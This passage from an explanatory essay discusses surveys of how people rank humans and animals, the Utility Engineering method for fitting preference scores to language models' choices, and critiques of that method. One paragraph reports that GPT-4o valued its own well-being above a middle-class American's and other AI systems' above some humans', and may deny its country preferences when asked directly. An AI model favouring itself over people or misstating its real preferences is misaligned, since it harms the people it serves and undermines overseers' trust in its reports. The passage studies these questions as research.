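People seem to consider both species and capacities, but to give species more weight. If only capacities mattered, most people would have called the second choice equal and put the chimpanzee first in the third, yet only 28.9 per cent put the more capable chimpanzee first. The 53.3 per cent who still chose the human were not a statistically significant majority. All three rows would look the same if only species mattered. In a similar study with less extreme differences, 66.0 per cent saved a human with lower capacities before a chimpanzee with higher ones.

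These choices are hard to reconcile with McMahan's view that species membership is as irrelevant to status as race. But they don't prove that people assign status by species alone. The human and the chimpanzee were described as equal in mental capacity, but participants might still have assumed that the human would live longer or be mourned by more people. Caviola and colleagues acknowledge that participants may also have imagined some subtler mental difference, despite being told there was none.

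Many participants did not treat humans as equals either. In the study with smaller differences in capacity, 32.4 per cent favoured the more capable of two humans, and 67.2 per cent said that saving either was equally right. In the study with larger differences, 51.4 per cent favoured the more capable human. Some may have thought, as Singer would, that the more capable person had more to lose by dying, without giving her a higher status. In both studies, people favoured the more capable individual more often when choosing between two chimpanzees than between two humans.

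Another study tested the idea that a being's status depends on what is typical of its kind. Caviola and colleagues asked 559 people to choose between humans and "Atlans", an imaginary alien species, or between humans and monkeys. One group read that Atlans typically have minds like ours, and another that their minds are typically basic. Averaged over choices involving more and less capable individuals, 55.1 per cent put humans before Atlans when the species typically had minds like ours, and 60.2 per cent did so when its minds were typically basic. The difference was not statistically significant, so what was typical of the species had little effect.

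However, 85.3 per cent put humans before monkeys. People were much readier to put humans ahead of monkeys than ahead of the second kind of Atlan, although both typically have basic minds and neither is human. People therefore don't simply place humans on one level and everyone else on another. We can't infer from this result where they would place the household robot. Artificial agents are also neither humans nor animals, but people may think of a robot as a device and of an extraterrestrial as a living stranger.

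Caviola and colleagues also asked whom a non-human rescuer should save. Many participants thought that every species should put its own members first, which resembles Williams's defence of loyalty to humans. Others tended to see humans as superior in an absolute sense, so that even a non-human should put them first. People who agree that a human rescuer should save the human may therefore disagree about whether a non-human rescuer should do the same.

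### Fitting a scale to an AI model's choices

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can answer thousands of such questions. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used the models' answers to test whether 23 of them had consistent preferences. The method has five steps.

1. Write short descriptions of possible outcomes. The main set had 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%".
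2. Show the model two outcomes and ask which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.
3. Ask repeatedly, swapping the order of the outcomes, and count how often the model picks each.
4. Find the set of scores that best fits these choices.
5. Check how well the scores predict the model's choices.

The fourth step uses a Thurstonian model, which treats each outcome's score as varying around an average. Let *μ* be the average and *σ*² the variance, a measure of how much the score varies. The probability that the model prefers outcome *x* to outcome *y* is then

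*P* = Φ[(*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*))],

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. Suppose that *x* has an average of 1, *y* has an average of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The fraction equals 1, and Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the language model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

To measure coherence, Mazeika and colleagues took more decisive and consistent answers as a sign that a model's preferences were complete. They tested transitivity by sampling groups of three outcomes and estimating how often the preferences formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, but the largest models did so less than 1 per cent of the time. The fitted scores also predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

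This is good evidence that the order is stable, but not that it expresses values. A program that always chose the longer description would never make circular choices either, because if A is longer than B and B is longer than C, A is longer than C. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with their highest score more than 60 per cent of the time. This makes it less likely that the scores reflect only the two-option format, though it still doesn't test how the models act.

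The format also can't distinguish equality from parity. If a model chooses the dog half the time and the robot half the time, it may regard them as equal, find them on a par, or have no settled preference. A model that always picks option A would also split its choices evenly between the dog and the robot when their order is swapped. Chang's test, which slightly improves one of the two options, could help tell equality from parity.

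### Exchange rates between lives

To compare the weight that models give to different beings, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number at stake. The beings could be people from different countries, animal species or particular individuals. For *N* units of a good *X*, such as lives in a certain country, they fitted the curve

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

where *a* and *b* are constants for that good. Two quantities of different goods are equivalent when their curves give the same score. For example, if *a* is 1 for two countries but *b* is higher by 2.3 for the first, one life there is worth about ten in the second, because ln 10 is about 2.3.

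Mazeika and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. It also valued lives in China above those in the United States, and lives in Pakistan above those in China. In a separate comparison of well-being, its choices implied that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AI systems above that of some humans. When asked directly, the model may deny preferring one country's population to another's.

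The curves are logarithmic, so going from 1 life to 10 adds as much as going from 100 to 1,000, and each extra life adds less than the one before. If *a* differs between two goods, there is no single rate between them, and their order can even reverse. For example, if dogs have *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, and robots have *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, then one dog scores 2 and one robot 0, but 100 dogs score 6.6 and 100 robots 9.2. The preferences are still transitive, but whether dogs rank above robots depends on how many there are of each.

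### Wording, order and the missing middle answer

A single forced choice gives a model no way to indicate that it values all lives equally. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tests how much this matters by comparing two scales for questions about the lives of people in different countries, a five-point scale with a midpoint for equal value and a four-point scale without one. On the four-point scale, the answers formed a hierarchy of countries. The paper gives this as a reason for caution about calling GPT-4o's exchange rates "deeply ingrained biases".

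The studies of people show why it matters to offer a neutral answer. More than a third of the children in Wilks and Caviola's study couldn't decide between a human and a dog. Without a neutral option, they would have appeared to have a preference, as would the 26.9 per cent who thought it equally right to save a human or an equally capable chimpanzee.

This objection is strongest when the numbers of lives are equal. A model that weighs two lives equally but must choose might always use a trivial tie-breaker, such as which country's name appeared more often in its training data. But a rate of ten to one implies that the model would choose one Japanese life over five American lives, whereas someone who values the lives equally and thinks numbers count would choose the five. A neutral option may also hide a real preference if training has taught the model that equality is the acceptable answer.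 Since forced choices and neutral scales can both mislead, a result that appeared in both would be more convincing.

Models' answers can also depend on details that should be irrelevant. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) found that rewording the questions changed few outcomes, but all six models chose substantially different options when the options were reordered. The tasks did not involve decisions about lives. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025), which gives models a questionnaire about utilitarian beliefs, also found that their replies differed significantly between versions of the instructions. It recommends using several versions of the instructions, each listing every available answer.

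Averaging across versions of a question, as Mazeika and colleagues do when they swap the order of the options, can cancel out a model's bias towards options in one position. It can also make the model's preferences look more stable than they are. If a model ranked the dog above the robot under one wording and the robot above the dog under another, it would look indifferent on average, even though it gave a definite answer each time.

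Models can also make the opposite mistake and overlook details that matter. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Schröder and colleagues changed the meaning of moral scenarios by slightly rewording them. People adjusted their judgments, but the models gave nearly identical ratings to both versions. This is a serious problem for rankings by intrinsic properties. If one description says that a robot feels pain and another says that it displays the word "pain", a model that gave both robots the same rank would be responding to the shared word rather than to whether each robot could suffer.

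Another test is to describe the same outcome in different ways. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which examines whether models' choices in particular situations match their stated principles, includes cases that describe a medical treatment by how many patients it saves or by how many die. If the two descriptions refer to the same result, a ranking of outcomes should not change between them. People often fail this test too, so a model that fails it could still have values, but its answers to one description would be a poor guide to its answers to another.

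### From a measured ranking to a justified one

A survey can show how people rank humans, animals and machines, but how much this matters depends on the theory of value. A simple subjectivist can treat each person's sincere answers as that person's own ranking, but the survey doesn't give a single ranking for everyone. Topolski and colleagues found a split of about 40 to 60, and Arrow's theorem limits how we can combine conflicting rankings into a collective one.

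Subjectivists who appeal to better-informed attitudes need to know what people would prefer if their mistakes were corrected. Caviola and colleagues came closer to measuring this by telling participants that the human and the chimpanzee had equal capacities. In the less extreme study, they excluded 41 people who still rated the chimpanzee's capacities lower, which supports Sebo's suspicion that people underestimate animals. But most of those who accepted that the capacities were equal still put the human first, so underestimating animals doesn't explain the whole preference.

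On a fitting-attitude theory, the percentage of people who hold a preference can't show that it is fitting. If 85 per cent of adults save a human before a dog, they may be responding to what humans merit, or they may share a prejudice. Likewise, in Rabinowicz's model, an ordering isn't permissible just because people hold it.

Findings about where a ranking comes from might still count against it. Kahane and Caviola (2022), in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, consider whether evidence about the sources of common intuitions about animals could debunk them. A debunking argument gives us reason to trust a belief less by showing that we would hold it whether or not it was true. For example, if people rank pigs below dogs only because they eat pigs, their ranking is weak evidence of what pigs are owed.

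Caviola and colleagues note that the case for putting humans first may weaken if it rests on factors that philosophers regard as morally irrelevant. Evidence that people rely on species can weaken that case only if species is such a factor. McMahan would say that it is, but Williams would disagree, and a study of how people rank humans and animals can't settle the question. A similar argument can be made against children's rankings. Wilks and Caviola point out that children in cities mostly meet animals as friendly, humanlike characters, which might lead them to rank animals too high.

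Agreement among AI models provides even less support. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar preferences, and suggest that this is because the models learned from much of the same text. If so, ten models that rank humans above dogs don't provide ten independent pieces of evidence, because they may mostly repeat the ranking of the people who wrote that text.

Developers can also change a model's ranking. Mazeika and colleagues used language models to simulate an assembly of American citizens, with profiles drawn from census data, and then trained a small model to match the assembly's preferences. The model's agreement with the majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. The same technique could train a model to put robots above people, and that ranking might be just as stable. Agreement with an assembly makes a model's ranking better justified only if there is some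 reason to trust the assembly.
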